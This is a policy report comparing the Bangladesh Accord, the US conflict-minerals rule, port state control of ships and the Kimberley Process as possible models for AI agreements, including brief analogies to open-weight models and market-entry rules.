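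When brands did help, they usually guaranteed larger orders. One opened a $40,000 letter of credit, a bank's promise of payment, to cover nearly half the cost of water pipes for firefighting. Few would lend money at low interest, pay for orders in advance or reconsider their prices, and some answered only after repeated reminders.

Most of these requests concerned fire alarms and sprinklers, which are expensive and tend to come last in a repair plan. By the Accord's own count, more than 70% of covered factories still lacked adequate alarm and sprinkler systems ten years after the programme began. Much of the most expensive work remained even though the factories' average progress on their original repair lists was 92%.

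### The High Court and the handover

Bangladesh's factory owners had only an advisory role in the Accord, and they resisted its extension. By the time the 2013 contract expired in May 2018, nearly 200 brands had signed a successor, the Transition Accord, which was to run until 31 May 2021. A national regulator could take over earlier only if a joint committee agreed unanimously that the conditions for a handover had been met. The committee included the unions, the brands, the factory owners' association (BGMEA), the government and the International Labour Organization, so the unions could block an early handover.

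The veto could not bind a Bangladeshi court. Smart Jeans, a supplier that had lost its signatory customers, went to the High Court in Dhaka, which ordered the Accord to close its office by 30 November 2018. The Accord appealed and won several postponements. In May 2019 it reached an agreement with BGMEA that allowed it to continue for a 281-day transition period, the trade publication Just Style reported.

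On 1 June 2020 the RMG Sustainability Council (RSC), named after the ready-made garment industry, took over the Accord's Bangladeshi staff, infrastructure and inspections, according to the International Accord's *RSC*. The 2018 text had envisaged a national regulator, but the RSC is a private body, and factory owners now share its governance with brands and unions. In its mission statement, the RSC promises to empower "all our customers", which is an odd phrase for an inspectorate to use if those customers include the factories it inspects.

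The new body, the RSC, kept important safeguards. Its engineers must act independently of the owners, brands and unions, and an independent chief safety officer decides whether a factory goes to Stage 3. In 2018 and 2019 the Accord's staff issued 167 Stage 1 notices and terminated 73 factories. In 2021 and 2022 the RSC issued 301 Stage 1 notices and terminated 42 factories. The RSC may have become more reluctant to cut factories off, the worst owners may already have gone, or the disruption of the pandemic may have led to leniency.

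The board's handling of workers' complaints gives clearer evidence of its influence. Any worker in a covered factory can complain confidentially about safety, and a factory that ignores the outcome can face escalation. But most complaints concern other things, such as wages and contracts. In the first eight months of 2023, workers made 378 complaints about safety and 1,366 about other matters. The RSC could only pass the non-safety complaints on to managers and brands.

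In November 2025 the Accord announced that the system would start covering such complaints that month at 1,000 factories, and at all factories from May 2026. By February the expansion was on hold. The International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026) reports that the rollout would instead begin with selected factories under a plan approved by the RSC's board. It does not identify who wanted the delay, but the unions and brands could no longer expand the system by agreeing between themselves.

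The handover did not end the brands' obligations, which remained in a separate contract with unions that a secretariat in Amsterdam monitors. Although the High Court could close an office in Dhaka, it had no power to release a German retailer from a promise to a union federation in Switzerland. Similarly, if an AI agreement's inspectors had to work in the deployer's country, that country could expel them while the contract remained in force elsewhere.

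### The agreements since 2018

The unions used the new contracts to remove some of the obstacles they had met in arbitration. The 2018 text fixed The Hague as the seat and the Permanent Court of Arbitration as administrator, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018). Parties would no longer have to negotiate either point after a dispute had begun. The governance documents listed in the International Accord's *Resources* now include labour arbitration and conciliation rules from 2021 alongside the UNCITRAL rules. Conciliation, in which a neutral person helps the parties reach a settlement, could be cheaper than a full case, but it could also produce even fewer public rulings on what the contract means.

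The International Accord replaced the Transition Accord on 1 September 2021. It ran for 26 months and began with 77 brands, including H&M, Inditex and Uniqlo, according to Fibre2Fashion's *77 brands commit to garment workers safety with International Accord* (2021). Its signatories promised to support the RSC and to set up programmes in other countries, the first of which was in Pakistan.

The present agreement took effect on 1 November 2023. The International Accord (2023) describes it as a framework, under which brands also sign a separate agreement for each country programme they join. It lasts three years and renews automatically for another three. The automatic renewal helps the unions, which had to recruit the brands again each time an earlier agreement expired. Grinter counted only 56 signatories on the first list published under the new agreement.

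By 9 September 2026, 300 brands had signed the Accord, more than had signed any earlier version. The International Accord (2026) reports that they are headquartered in 26 countries and buy about $26 billion of goods a year from Bangladesh and Pakistan. Their suppliers there include more than 2,000 factories with over 3.4 million workers. Bangladesh accounts for 248 of the brands and 2.8 million of the workers.

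### The explosion at Ashulia

On the evening of 20 September 2026, compressed gas exploded at a garment complex in Ashulia, an industrial area north-west of Dhaka. The factory's mains gas pressure was low, so it took gas from cylinders on lorries. Ahmed (2026), in *How did the cylinder truck explode at Ashulia?*, reports that seven or eight of these lorries stood beside the factory wall, each carrying 25 to 30 cylinders. The Fire Service found five bodies in one lorry, and flying debris killed a 55-year-old woman. The Fire Service counted seven dead the next day, and the Accord later reported at least nine.

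Investigators have given different accounts of the cause. Fire Service officers said the cylinders had expired and that supplying a factory in this way was illegal. They suspected excess pressure or a technical fault. The RSC's engineers thought a spark from an electric supply line near the boundary might have ignited the gas. Both accounts are preliminary, and both could be true if the cylinders were leaking.

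The Accord has not said whether it covered the factory, Pretty Composite Textiles. By contrast, after a fire in Dhaka's Mirpur district killed at least 16 people, the Accord said that to its knowledge no signatory had listed the premises. The Ashulia factory probably did fall under the RSC, whose engineers examined the site and spoke to managers and safety committee members. The RSC's rules call for such a visit after an incident at a covered factory. But the RSC also inspects some factories that join through the owners' associations, so its involvement does not prove that a signatory brand was buying there. In its statement on Ashulia, the Accord offered condolences and promised further monitoring but announced no action against the factory or any buyer.

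Even if the factory was covered, the lorries may have fallen outside what the engineers check. The programme deals with fire, electrical, structural and boiler hazards inside factories, and its scope has grown in response to accidents. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a covered factory, and killed at least ten people. Grinter reported that Accord engineers had inspected the building and that the factory had completed the fire separation of its boiler room. But the programme did not yet cover boilers.

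The Accord began a boiler pilot in 2018. By June 2026 engineers had inspected 3,128 of 4,007 boilers, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). All 641 boilers with critical defects had been repaired or shut down. Factories reported fixing 73% of all boiler problems, but engineers had confirmed only 13% as fixed, partly because regular follow-up visits did not start until June 2025. For fire, electrical and structural hazards, the confirmed figure was 81%.

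Any rule on gas deliveries would have to come through the RSC's technical standards or a new contract. The Bangladesh agreement expires on 31 December 2026, and in April the brands and unions were preparing to negotiate its renewal.

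## The case against rules on buyers: conflict minerals

The Accord bound only companies that signed it, and for two years it required them to keep ordering from the factories they were trying to make safe. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US conflict-minerals law, binds companies without their consent and leaves them free to stop buying from central Africa. Critics argue that many companies stopped, that Congolese miners lost their livelihoods, and that armed groups moved on to gold.

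Militias and some army units in eastern Congo make money from mines by charging diggers for entry and taxing their output. Congress passed a law requiring companies to report publicly where their metals came from, expecting that fighters would then lose this income. It also told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to check whether the law worked. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) is the last of 18 reports on the subject.

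### What a company has to do

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, turned the law into a detailed rule in 2012. The first reports covered 2013 and were due on 31 May 2014, according to the SEC's *Conflict Minerals* (2012). The rule applies to companies that trade publicly in the United States and make products that need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold, or hire others to make them. This covers a great deal of manufacturing, since tin is in solder and tantalum is in the capacitors of most phones. Private companies file nothing, though the law firm Ropes & Gray notes that many do similar work because their customers ask for it.

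Suppose an American company sells a tablet with tantalum in its capacitors. It must first make a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", which means asking its suppliers in good faith where the metal came from. The rule prescribes no method, and most companies send a standard industry questionnaire. If the company has no reason to think the tantalum came from Congo or one of its nine neighbours, or if the metal came from scrap, it only has to file a short form describing the inquiry.

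If the tantalum may have come from one of those ten countries, the company must trace its chain of custody under a recognised due diligence framework. In practice, this means following guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The 2012 rule also required a longer, independently audited report that named the smelters and countries of origin, described the search for the mine, and listed any products "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The company files every year and posts the filing on its website.

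A company whose tantalum came from a militia's mine could comply with the law by reporting that fact, and only customers and investors could then penalize it. The law gave miners no claim against the company.

The procedure also makes buying nothing from central Africa the cheapest way to comply. A company that buys its tantalum in Australia can stop after the first inquiry, while one that buys in Congo has to go on to due diligence, however well run the mine is. Section 1502 has no equivalent of the Accord's promise to maintain orders.

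### Why tracing runs into the smelter

The metals start at thousands of mines and end in thousands of companies' products. A Congolese official told GAO that the country had 4,000 to 5,000 mines for the four metals, and a manufacturer may have about 1,000 suppliers spread over many tiers. The metals pass through smelters and refiners in between, and there are so few of these worldwide that GAO calls them a "choke point". A smelter melts ore from different mines together, so nobody can examine a capacitor and tell where its metal was mined. But an auditor who checks what one smelter buys has checked the metal for all of its customers.

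Industry groups built audit programmes around this point, and the best known is the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process. An estimated 79% of the companies that filed in 2023 used data from such a programme.

The rule's weakness is that it places no duty on smelters or on many of the companies that buy directly from them. Some smelters have left the audit programmes, and some argue that they never needed to join. Those that take part regard their sources as commercial secrets, so an audit programme may tell the tablet company only that its smelter buys from "high-risk" or "low-risk" places, or give it a pooled list of every country that supplies any smelter in the programme.

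A company can do what the rule asks and still not know where its metal was mined. GAO drew a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 reports filed in 2023. It estimated that 94% of companies carried out due diligence, and that 62% of those could not determine whether their minerals came from Congo or its neighbours. The margin of error is up to ten percentage points. Only 15% could say whether their minerals had financed armed groups, and all of them said the minerals had not.

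French Hill and Bill Huizenga, the two leaders of the House Financial Services Committee, cite a 2015 estimate in their letter to President Trump of 2 June 2026 that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance with Section 1502. More than a thousand companies file under the section and separately send questionnaires down supply chains that lead to many of the same smelters, whereas the Accord's brands shared one team of engineers.

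### How enforcement weakened

The National Association of Manufacturers, the main US manufacturing lobby group, sued the SEC over the rule. In April 2014 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of it but struck down the requirement that companies describe products as not found to be conflict free, ruling that compelling them to say this violated the First Amendment. The court reaffirmed its decision on rehearing in August 2015.

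The ruling removed the part of the rule that ordinary shoppers could most easily have used. The judges had not struck down the audit requirement, but in response to the ruling the SEC's staff announced in April 2014 that a company would need an independent audit only if it chose to call a product "DRC conflict free". Few companies had any reason to do so. GAO found that seven of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023 submitted an audit.

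In April 2017, after the final judgment in the case, the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance went further in a second staff statement. It said it would not recommend enforcement against companies that filed only the short form, even where the rule required due diligence. The staff described the statement as temporary, and it does not bind the SEC's commissioners, who could still bring a case. Ropes & Gray confirms that the statement still applied to filings due on 1 June 2026.

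The 2017 statement changed less than might have been expected. Most companies still attach the longer report, according to Ropes & Gray, partly because they already know how to produce it and the statement is unclear. Someone in the industry told GAO that companies keep reporting because they fear losing business. Even so, the number of filers fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, then rose to 1,017 in 2023. SEC officials attribute the decline to mergers and companies leaving the stock market, while people in the industry suspect that some companies no longer expect a penalty.

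The rule also stayed in place after The Intercept (2017) published a leaked draft of a presidential memorandum that would have waived it for two years. National Law Review's *Executive Order on Conflict Minerals?* reported that Trump had signed no such order by 14 February of that year.

### Buyers left before the rule existed

The most damaging part of the critics' case concerns events before any company had to file anything. Congress passed the law in July 2010, but the SEC did not adopt its rule until August 2012. On 11 September 2010 the Congolese president, Joseph Kabila, suspended mining in three eastern provinces, North Kivu, South Kivu and Maniema, and the ban lasted until March 2011. On 1 April 2011 a coalition of large electronics companies stopped buying tin, tantalum and tungsten from smelters that could not prove their minerals had not funded the conflict. Hardly any smelter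 handling Congolese ore could have proved that so soon.

In a 2023 study that GAO summarises, the economist Jeffrey Bloem estimated that the law cut the number of workers at tin, tantalum and tungsten mines by 42% to 51%. He used data from mines that the International Peace Information Service, a Belgian research institute, visited between 2009 and 2017. Hill and Huizenga also cite a 2014 open letter in which 70 researchers and observers, many of them Congolese, wrote that miners had joined militias for quick cash because they had no other work.

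A Rwandan mining minister, Evode Imena, told Congress in 2015 that the result was an "Africa-free" minerals market, not a conflict-free one. NAM similarly says that many companies, suppliers and smelters decided it made more sense to source nothing from the Congo region. NAM has opposed the law from the start, and its 2011 forecast that compliance would initially cost between $9.4 billion and $16 billion looks far too high compared with the $709 million estimate. But the electronics companies' boycott supports its account of the withdrawal.

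The evidence that buyers are still staying away is weaker. Hill and Huizenga present the "Africa-free" market as a current problem, but their witness spoke in 2015. GAO estimates that in that year, 29% of filers said after their first inquiry that their minerals might have come from Congo or its neighbours. By 2023 that share had risen to 47%, while the share that ruled those countries out had fallen from 19% to 15%. If companies were still leaving central Africa, both figures should have moved the other way. Better tracing may explain some of the change, and the filings don't show how much metal each company bought, so they cannot prove that trade recovered. But they make a permanent boycott by American companies unlikely.

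### What happened to the violence

GAO tested whether the law had reduced violence by comparing territories (districts) of eastern Congo from July 2004 to December 2022. It counted a territory as strongly affected if it lay in one of the three provinces where Kabila banned mining or contained a mine on a 2011 State Department map of conflict zones. It then compared how violence changed after July 2010 in these territories and in the others. The analysis controlled for fixed differences between territories, events that affected the whole region in the same month, and changes in mineral prices, rainfall and earlier violence. The data on battles and attacks came from the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED) database, which is built from news and local reports.

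GAO found no sign that violence had fallen. In affected territories with small-scale gold mines, violence rose. In the average such territory, the chance of at least one violent event in a given month was 43% to 95% higher than the average before the law. GAO found no similar rise around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. A separate analysis found that the law had probably made no difference in eight neighbouring countries.

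GAO describes the change around gold mines as a "spread" of violence, which is a weaker claim than it sounds. A measure of whether a territory had any violence in a month rises when the same number of attacks reaches more places. GAO's staff told the SEC that they meant "spread" in this sense. Some versions of the analysis also found more violent events in the affected gold territories, but others did not.

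GAO largely followed a method that the economists Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim had used in 2017 on data that ended in 2012. Parker and Vadheim found that the law increased looting of civilians and shifted battles between militias towards gold territories. They argue that an armed group living off a tin mine loses its income when the buyers leave, and can then rob civilians or fight for a mine that still has buyers.

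Later researchers mostly agree. Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt reported in 2018 that the law increased fighting, looting and attacks on civilians in territories with a typical number of gold mines. Bloem found that it roughly doubled the probability of conflict in Congo through 2016, and suggests that men who lost mining work became easier to recruit.

The main disagreement comes from Bok Baik and three colleagues, who studied the period after companies began filing in 2014. They found that conflicts in the mining regions of Congo and its neighbours fell by about 35% relative to other regions. GAO left this result out because the study had no data from before 2010 and did not separate Congo from its neighbours. The lack of earlier data is a serious problem, because if the law drove violence up in 2011 and 2012, a fall after 2014 might be only a partial return to normal.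 But Baik and colleagues also found that conflict became less likely around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines and more likely around gold mines, which fits the earlier studies.

### The SEC's objections

The SEC's staff objected to a draft of GAO's report in a long letter. They argued that disclosure could not have caused effects in 2010, four years before the first disclosure. They pointed out that the law covered all of eastern Congo, so no territory was a true comparison group. They also listed other events that might have raised violence in the affected territories, including Kabila's mining ban and the rebellion by the armed group M23 in 2012 and 2013.

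GAO answered that July 2010 was the right date because companies and governments had begun to prepare as soon as Congress passed the law. It treated the mining ban and the boycott as responses to the law, and so as part of its effect. GAO added that its method would understate the harm if violence spilled over into the comparison territories. It did change its wording, from saying that the rule caused the spread of violence to saying that the rule was "associated with" it.

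Kabila's ban is the most difficult of these points for GAO. The SEC's staff cite research by the International Peace Information Service, which reported that some observers thought a mass rape in the summer of 2010 had prompted the ban. If they were right, the estimates attribute the effects of a Congolese decision to an American law. GAO used the ban to decide which territories counted as affected, so its method cannot separate the ban's effects from the law's.

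The M23 objection is weaker. SEC staff say M23's violence seemed to be concentrated around the city of Goma, but GAO's list shows no small-scale gold mines in Goma or the surrounding territory of Nyiragongo. The rebellion might explain a general rise in violence, but it does not readily explain why the rise was tied to gold.

There is therefore strong evidence that the law did not bring peace to eastern Congo, fairly strong evidence that violence shifted towards gold, and weaker evidence on how much of that shift the law caused. Experts told GAO that they would not have expected the rule alone to reduce violence much, because armed groups have other income. M23, for example, made an average of $27,000 a month by taxing pedestrians carrying goods at a single crossing into Uganda. Unlike the factory owners in Bangladesh, who could fix the dangers they had caused, the people causing the harm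 in Congo were outside the supply chain, and many of them could do without it.

### Why gold escaped

The law treats gold like the other three metals, but most of Congo's gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, whose buyers the SEC does not regulate. Gold is also worth far more by weight, is easier to melt, and keeps less of the surrounding rock that might reveal its origin. Most gold from small mines leaves through neighbouring countries without papers, usually bound for Dubai. Congo's own taxes make this smuggling worse. The campaign group IMPACT calculated in 2021 that the costs of exporting such gold legally came to 12% or 19% of its value, depending on the province.

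The clothing industry did not face this kind of relocation. The fighters stayed in eastern Congo but switched to gold, whose buyers were beyond the reach of the rules. This suggests that open-weight models could become a similar alternative under an AI agreement that bound only the developers of closed models.

Tin, tantalum and tungsten did better than gold. Industry schemes put ore from approved mines into tagged bags and record each transfer as far as the smelter. The State Department reported in a 2017 cable that reforms resulting from such schemes had reduced armed groups' presence around these mines but not around gold mines. The International Peace Information Service visited 829 mines between January 2021 and April 2023. Armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfered at 55% of the gold sites and 35% of the others.

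A rate of 35% after a decade of tagging is still high, and the tags are easy to abuse. The campaign group Global Witness reported in 2022 that the most widely used scheme had tagged ore from unapproved mines, some controlled by armed groups, as if it came from approved ones. By December 2023, United Nations investigators had found that checks on the three metals had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu.

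### Would stricter enforcement have worked?

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter to US President Donald Trump opposing suspension of conflict minerals regulations* argues, as other defenders of the law do, that the law has brought progress and that suspending it would let armed groups profit. The US aid agency USAID told GAO that the Congolese government credits the law with cutting armed groups' income from illegal taxes and raising its own revenue, and wants it to continue. This weakens the claim that Americans simply imposed the law on Congo, though a government that collects more tax may see the law differently from a miner who lost work.

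Weak enforcement can explain many of the law's failings. Companies had little reason to press smelters for better answers when they no longer needed an audit and the SEC's staff had said they would not pursue missing due diligence. The legal scholar Jeff Schwartz, whom Hill and Huizenga quote in support of ending the rule, concluded in 2016 that the filings held too little information for the law to work as intended. But he blamed companies' compliance efforts as well as the law and the SEC's rules, so his conclusion supports enforcing the rule as much as repealing it.

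But weak enforcement cannot explain the first wave of harm. The boycott began in 2011, when companies were expecting a strict rule, and the looting that Parker and Vadheim measured happened before the end of 2012. Tougher penalties would have made Congolese tin riskier to buy, so on their own they might have driven away more buyers. Stricter enforcement would have helped miners only if something also kept companies buying from mines that passed inspection, as the Accord tried to do for factories.

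### The European version

The European Union's conflict-minerals regulation, which has applied in full since January 2021, instead covers companies that import the four metals or their ores into the EU. It requires them to identify and reduce risks in their supply chains in line with the OECD's guidance, and national authorities check that they do. The regulation does not cover metal inside finished goods, so a tablet assembled in Asia can enter Europe without a check under the regulation on where its tantalum came from.

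The European design deals with two of the American law's problems. An importer of tantalum metal often buys straight from a smelter, so it has far fewer tiers to trace than a tablet company. The regulation also applies to conflict-affected and high-risk areas worldwide, so it penalizes ten African countries less, though importers can still avoid whichever areas look risky. The regulation does no more than the American law about gold that goes to Dubai and stays outside Europe. GAO's data cover only the regulation's first two years and include no separate estimate of its effect.

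### The attempt to end the rule in 2026

Opponents of the law have tried both Congress and the White House this year. In January, Huizenga introduced a repeal bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 7085* (2026). The Financial Services Committee approved it by 30 votes to 24 on 22 January, according to wtfvote.us' *119-hr7085* (2026), a page that tracks the bill. The full House had not voted on it by mid-June, and it will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in January 2027.

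In their June letter, Hill and Huizenga asked Trump to end the rule without waiting for Congress, or at least to revise or waive it. They argued that the rule keeps American companies out of central Africa and leaves the region's minerals to China. NAM also asked the State Department to consider invoking the law's sunset clause.

The president can end the requirements only once armed groups are no longer directly involved in the minerals trade and benefiting from it, but can waive them by finding that a waiver serves national security. The evidence the critics themselves cite suggests that the condition for ending them would be hard to meet. United Nations investigators reported in June 2024 that M23 and other groups still controlled the minerals trade in part of North Kivu. Congo and Rwanda signed a peace agreement in June 2025, but in August 2026 a group of 54 members of Congress described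 the conflict as continuing, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). They were objecting to a separate agreement that gives American companies a right of first offer on Congolese mining concessions.

Trump does not appear to have acted on the June request, and the SEC is not known to be planning a change of its own. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2026) summarises the items on the SEC's 2026 agenda that matter most to listed companies. They include withdrawing the climate-disclosure rules but not the conflict-minerals rule.

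## The case for checks by states at the point of entry: ships and diamonds

An American company that finds a militia's tantalum in its tablets is supposed to report it, but no official stops the metal at the border. Supporters of checks at the point of entry want officials there to hold whatever arrives to a standard, regardless of the rules in the place it comes from. Groups of governments have done this with merchant ships since 1982 and with rough diamonds since 2003, and the ship inspections have worked much better.

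### Flags of convenience and the *Amoco Cadiz*

Every merchant ship has to register in a country, called its flag state. NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *Flags of Convenience* explains that the law of the sea gives the flag state primary responsibility for the ship, including inspecting it and certifying its crew. The ship is supposed to have a "genuine link" to the country, but many registries accept ships from owners anywhere. Critics call these flags of convenience, because an owner can choose whichever is cheapest or least demanding. Like the factory auditors in Bangladesh and Pakistan, the registry earns its fees from the owner it is supposed to police.

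In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker bound for Rotterdam, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tons of crude oil. *History • Mission*, a page by the German flag administration (Deutsche Flagge), blames a steering gear failure, poor monitoring of the ship's condition, inadequate crew training and weak safety management on board. As the flag state, Liberia was responsible for preventing most of these problems, but the oil reached the French coast.

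Shortly before the spill, several European countries had agreed in The Hague to inspect labour conditions on foreign ships, according to the European Maritime Safety Agency's page *Regional Memoranda of Understanding*. After the accident, they added ship safety and pollution. Fourteen countries agreed on the expanded agreement, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (the Paris MoU), which took effect on 1 July 1982.

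### From risk score to ban

A 20-year-old bulk carrier registered in Tanzania and heading for a port in the region would score two risk points for being a bulk carrier, one for being more than 12 years old, and two for a flag with a very poor record. Five points make it a high-risk ship. According to the Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile*, a badly performing shipping company adds two points, and two or more detentions in the past three years add one.

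A ship's score determines how often authorities inspect it. According to the Danish Maritime Authority's *Inspection intervals*, they inspect high-risk ships every six months, standard ones every year and low-risk ones every three years. Once the interval has passed, they must inspect the ship at its next port call.

Under the rules reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (2019), inspectors check ships against international conventions on matters such as safety at sea, pollution and seafarers' working conditions. Inspectors must give ships from states outside a convention "no more favourable treatment" than others, so a flag state cannot shield its ships by not joining. Inspectors may have no commercial interest in the ship or the port, and may not work for the companies that issue ships' certificates.

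If inspectors find a clearly hazardous defect, they can detain the ship until the owner has dealt with it, or let it sail to a repair yard if the port cannot do the work. The owner must pay for the inspection that led to the detention, or provide a guarantee, before the ship can leave. The owner can appeal, but the ship stays in port in the meantime. The delay is probably the main penalty for most owners, since a detained ship earns nothing.

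Repeated detentions lead to a ban. Dutch inspectors detained the Tanzanian-flagged *Ceyo* in Amsterdam on 24 November 2025, its third detention in the Paris MoU region in 24 months. Paris MoU's *M/V "CEYO"* (2026) announced that ports across the region would refuse it entry. A first ban lasts at least three months, a second at least twelve, and a third at least two years. After a third ban, the ship can return only if it has moved to a flag with a good record and a well-rated company manages it. Otherwise the ban is permanent.

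Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 45 bans on ships from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 33 were for repeated detentions, 11 for failing to turn up at the agreed repair yard, and one for sailing while under detention.

### Grading the flags

The Paris MoU also grades flag states. It counts how often inspectors detained each flag's ships over three years, and tests whether the number is clearly above or below an allowed rate of 7%. A flag goes on the Black List if its detentions exceed

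N × p + 0.5 + z × √(N × p × (1 − p))

where N is the number of inspections, p is 0.07 and z is 1.645, the value for 95% certainty. Subtracting the last two terms instead of adding them gives the limit for the White List, and flags between the limits are Grey. The square root allows for luck, which matters more for a flag with few inspections. Flags with fewer than 30 get no grade.

Inspectors checked Cameroon's ships 138 times from 2023 to 2025 and detained them 44 times. The allowed rate would have meant about ten detentions, and any number above 15 put Cameroon on the Black List. Liberia's ships had 276 detentions in 6,319 inspections, below the country's White List limit of 408.

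Liberia, whose flag the *Amoco Cadiz* flew, is now on the White List, as are Panama and the Marshall Islands. These three big open registries accounted for 35% of inspections in 2025. Part of the reason they are on the list may be that a ship can be low-risk only if its flag is there. A registry that drops off the list exposes all its customers to more frequent inspections, so it has a reason to refuse bad ships.

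The 7% yardstick is generous, though. Inspectors detained Panamanian ships in 5.9% of inspections, well above the average for all flags, yet Panama is still on the White list. Panamanian ships also received seven of the 45 bans, the most of any flag, but Panama's fleet is one of the largest. New lists with high, medium and low grades are due to replace the three colours in July 2027.

Many flag states leave the surveys to private companies, including two that also inspected garment factories. Bureau Veritas audited New Wave for Loblaws, and RINA certified Ali Enterprises weeks before the fire. For ships, the Paris MoU publishes how often inspectors detain a vessel over a defect for which the certifier was responsible. In 2025 that happened in 10 of 4,092 inspections involving Bureau Veritas and 11 of 2,473 involving RINA, and the Paris MoU rates both companies' performance as high. The comparison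 is loose because certifying a ship is very different from certifying a clothing factory, but a ship's certifier knows that a government inspector may come aboard soon afterwards and publish what the certifier missed.

### How well it works

Paris MoU inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and found defects in 60% of them. They detained ships 688 times, or in 4.18% of inspections, compared with 2.99% in 2019. The authorities issued 19 bans, up from 15 the year before. The annual report treats the higher detention rate as a possible sign of falling standards, but it found no single type of defect behind the rise, and the rate was already about 3.9% in 2016 and 2017. Because inspectors look for risky ships, the rate can also rise when they get better at finding them.

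The *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2009/16/EC* (2024) states that ships calling at EU ports have become safer over the past decade. The EU was hardly neutral in judging its own system, and safer ship design may explain some of the improvement. The system also misses many dangerous ships. TradeWinds reports research finding that more than 70% of vessels in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not had a port inspection anywhere that year. The rules account for some of that gap, since a low-risk ship may go three years between inspections. But the researchers thought better use of accident data could nearly halve the number of risky ships that inspectors overlook.

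### Did the bad ships go elsewhere?

The Paris MoU (2024) observed that ships carrying goods for mainland Europe have "virtually no choice" but to unload at a port under its rules, so most of this cargo cannot avoid inspectors.

Some owners change a ship's flag or certifier instead of its route. *Do Port State Control inspections influence flag- and class-hopping phenomena in shipping?* uses six years of inspection data on 7,500 vessels. Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to switch flag and to switch certifier, and those that had switched before were more likely to switch again. Either change can lower a ship's risk score, but it does not remove all the points, because the ship's own detentions and its company's record still count.

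It is harder to tell whether the worst ships moved to other regions' ports. If Europe had simply pushed them to Asia, detentions there should have risen. Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* reports a record 35,546 inspections and another fall in the detention rate. For the Black Sea, IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025* gives a detention rate of 9.07%, apparently per ship inspected, the highest since that region introduced its current inspection regime. These figures are weak evidence because the regions choose and count ships differently, the war in Ukraine has disrupted Black Sea shipping, and data for 2025 cannot show where ships went after 1982.

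Other regions have at least become less of a refuge. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, promoted nine regional agreements, according to its *Port State Control*. Several copied the Paris model.

The clearest way for a ship to escape port inspection is never to enter a port in the region. In May 2026 the Paris MoU (2026) acknowledged the "inherent limitations" of port inspections against ships that deliberately avoid its ports, some of which pass close to its members' coasts. The *Amoco Cadiz* was on its way to a European port, so today's inspectors could have examined it on an earlier visit. They would have no such chance with a tanker passing Brittany on its way from the Baltic to Asia, though it could spill just as much oil. Market-entry rules for AI would have the same limit, because they could stop only the systems that try to enter the market.

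False flags make such ships harder to trace. PortCalls' *IMO Legal Committee approves new ship registration guidelines* (2026) reports that the IMO's legal committee heard of 529 ships flying false flags in the past year. The committee's guidelines are voluntary, and Infomarine's *IMO approves new guidelines on ship registration* (2026) notes that no binding international framework governs registration. According to Lloyd's List, EU sanctions officials see progress in the number of formerly stateless ships that now have a real registration, but many of these ships have moved to legal flags with some of the worst safety records.

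### An agreement without a treaty

The Paris MoU is an administrative agreement between 27 maritime authorities, the national offices that regulate shipping, according to Paris MoU's *History*. It is not a treaty. Authorities join voluntarily, but they must first ratify the relevant conventions and have enough trained inspectors, according to Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*. Russia's membership has been suspended since May 2022. The agreement's wording on bans only "recommended" that authorities refuse a ship entry.

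The European Union made the Paris MoU's system of ship inspections law. After the tanker *Braer* ran aground in 1993, EU governments set out to formalise the system, according to the UK government (2024), and they adopted a first directive in 1995. The current directive makes decisions of the Paris MoU's committee binding on EU members, according to EMSA. Under the directive, a member state "shall refuse access" in cases where the Paris text only recommends a ban. Paris MoU members outside the EU, such as Canada and Britain, rely on their own laws. EU members must put the latest changes, listed in EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/3099* (2024), into national law by 6 July 2027.

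Members can still block one another's changes to the rules. The committee works by consensus, and under the 2019 text a single authority's objection could stop an amendment even after two-thirds had voted for it. But an authority can detain a ship without anyone's agreement, and the text expressly preserves each authority's powers within its own jurisdiction. Tanzania could complain about the detention of the *Ceyo* but could not vote to release the ship.

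### The Kimberley Process

In the 1990s, rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for their wars partly by selling rough diamonds. Campaign groups, including Global Witness, publicised the trade, and in 2000 African producer countries called a meeting in Kimberley, South Africa. The scheme that followed, the Kimberley Process, started in January 2003.

The government of a country that exports rough diamonds must seal them in a tamper-resistant container and issue a certificate that the shipment contains no conflict diamonds. Officials in the importing country check the seal and the certificate. Members of the scheme may trade rough diamonds only with one another. The 60 current members, counting the EU as one, account for almost all of the world's production, so a country outside the scheme has hardly any legal buyers. On paper this is a stronger check than the one on ships, because it can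 shut out a whole country.

In 2004 the members of the Kimberley Process removed the Republic of Congo, the smaller neighbour of the Democratic Republic of Congo, because it was exporting far more diamonds than it could plausibly have mined. They let it back in three years later, after it had improved its controls.

The scheme defines conflict diamonds much more narrowly than most buyers would guess, as rough stones that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments. Stones do not count if a government's own soldiers seize them or kill miners for them. The scheme does not cover polished diamonds. Once a dealer has mixed rough stones from several countries, the next certificate can give their origin as mixed.

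Members also decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The diamond industry and campaign groups attend as observers, without a vote.

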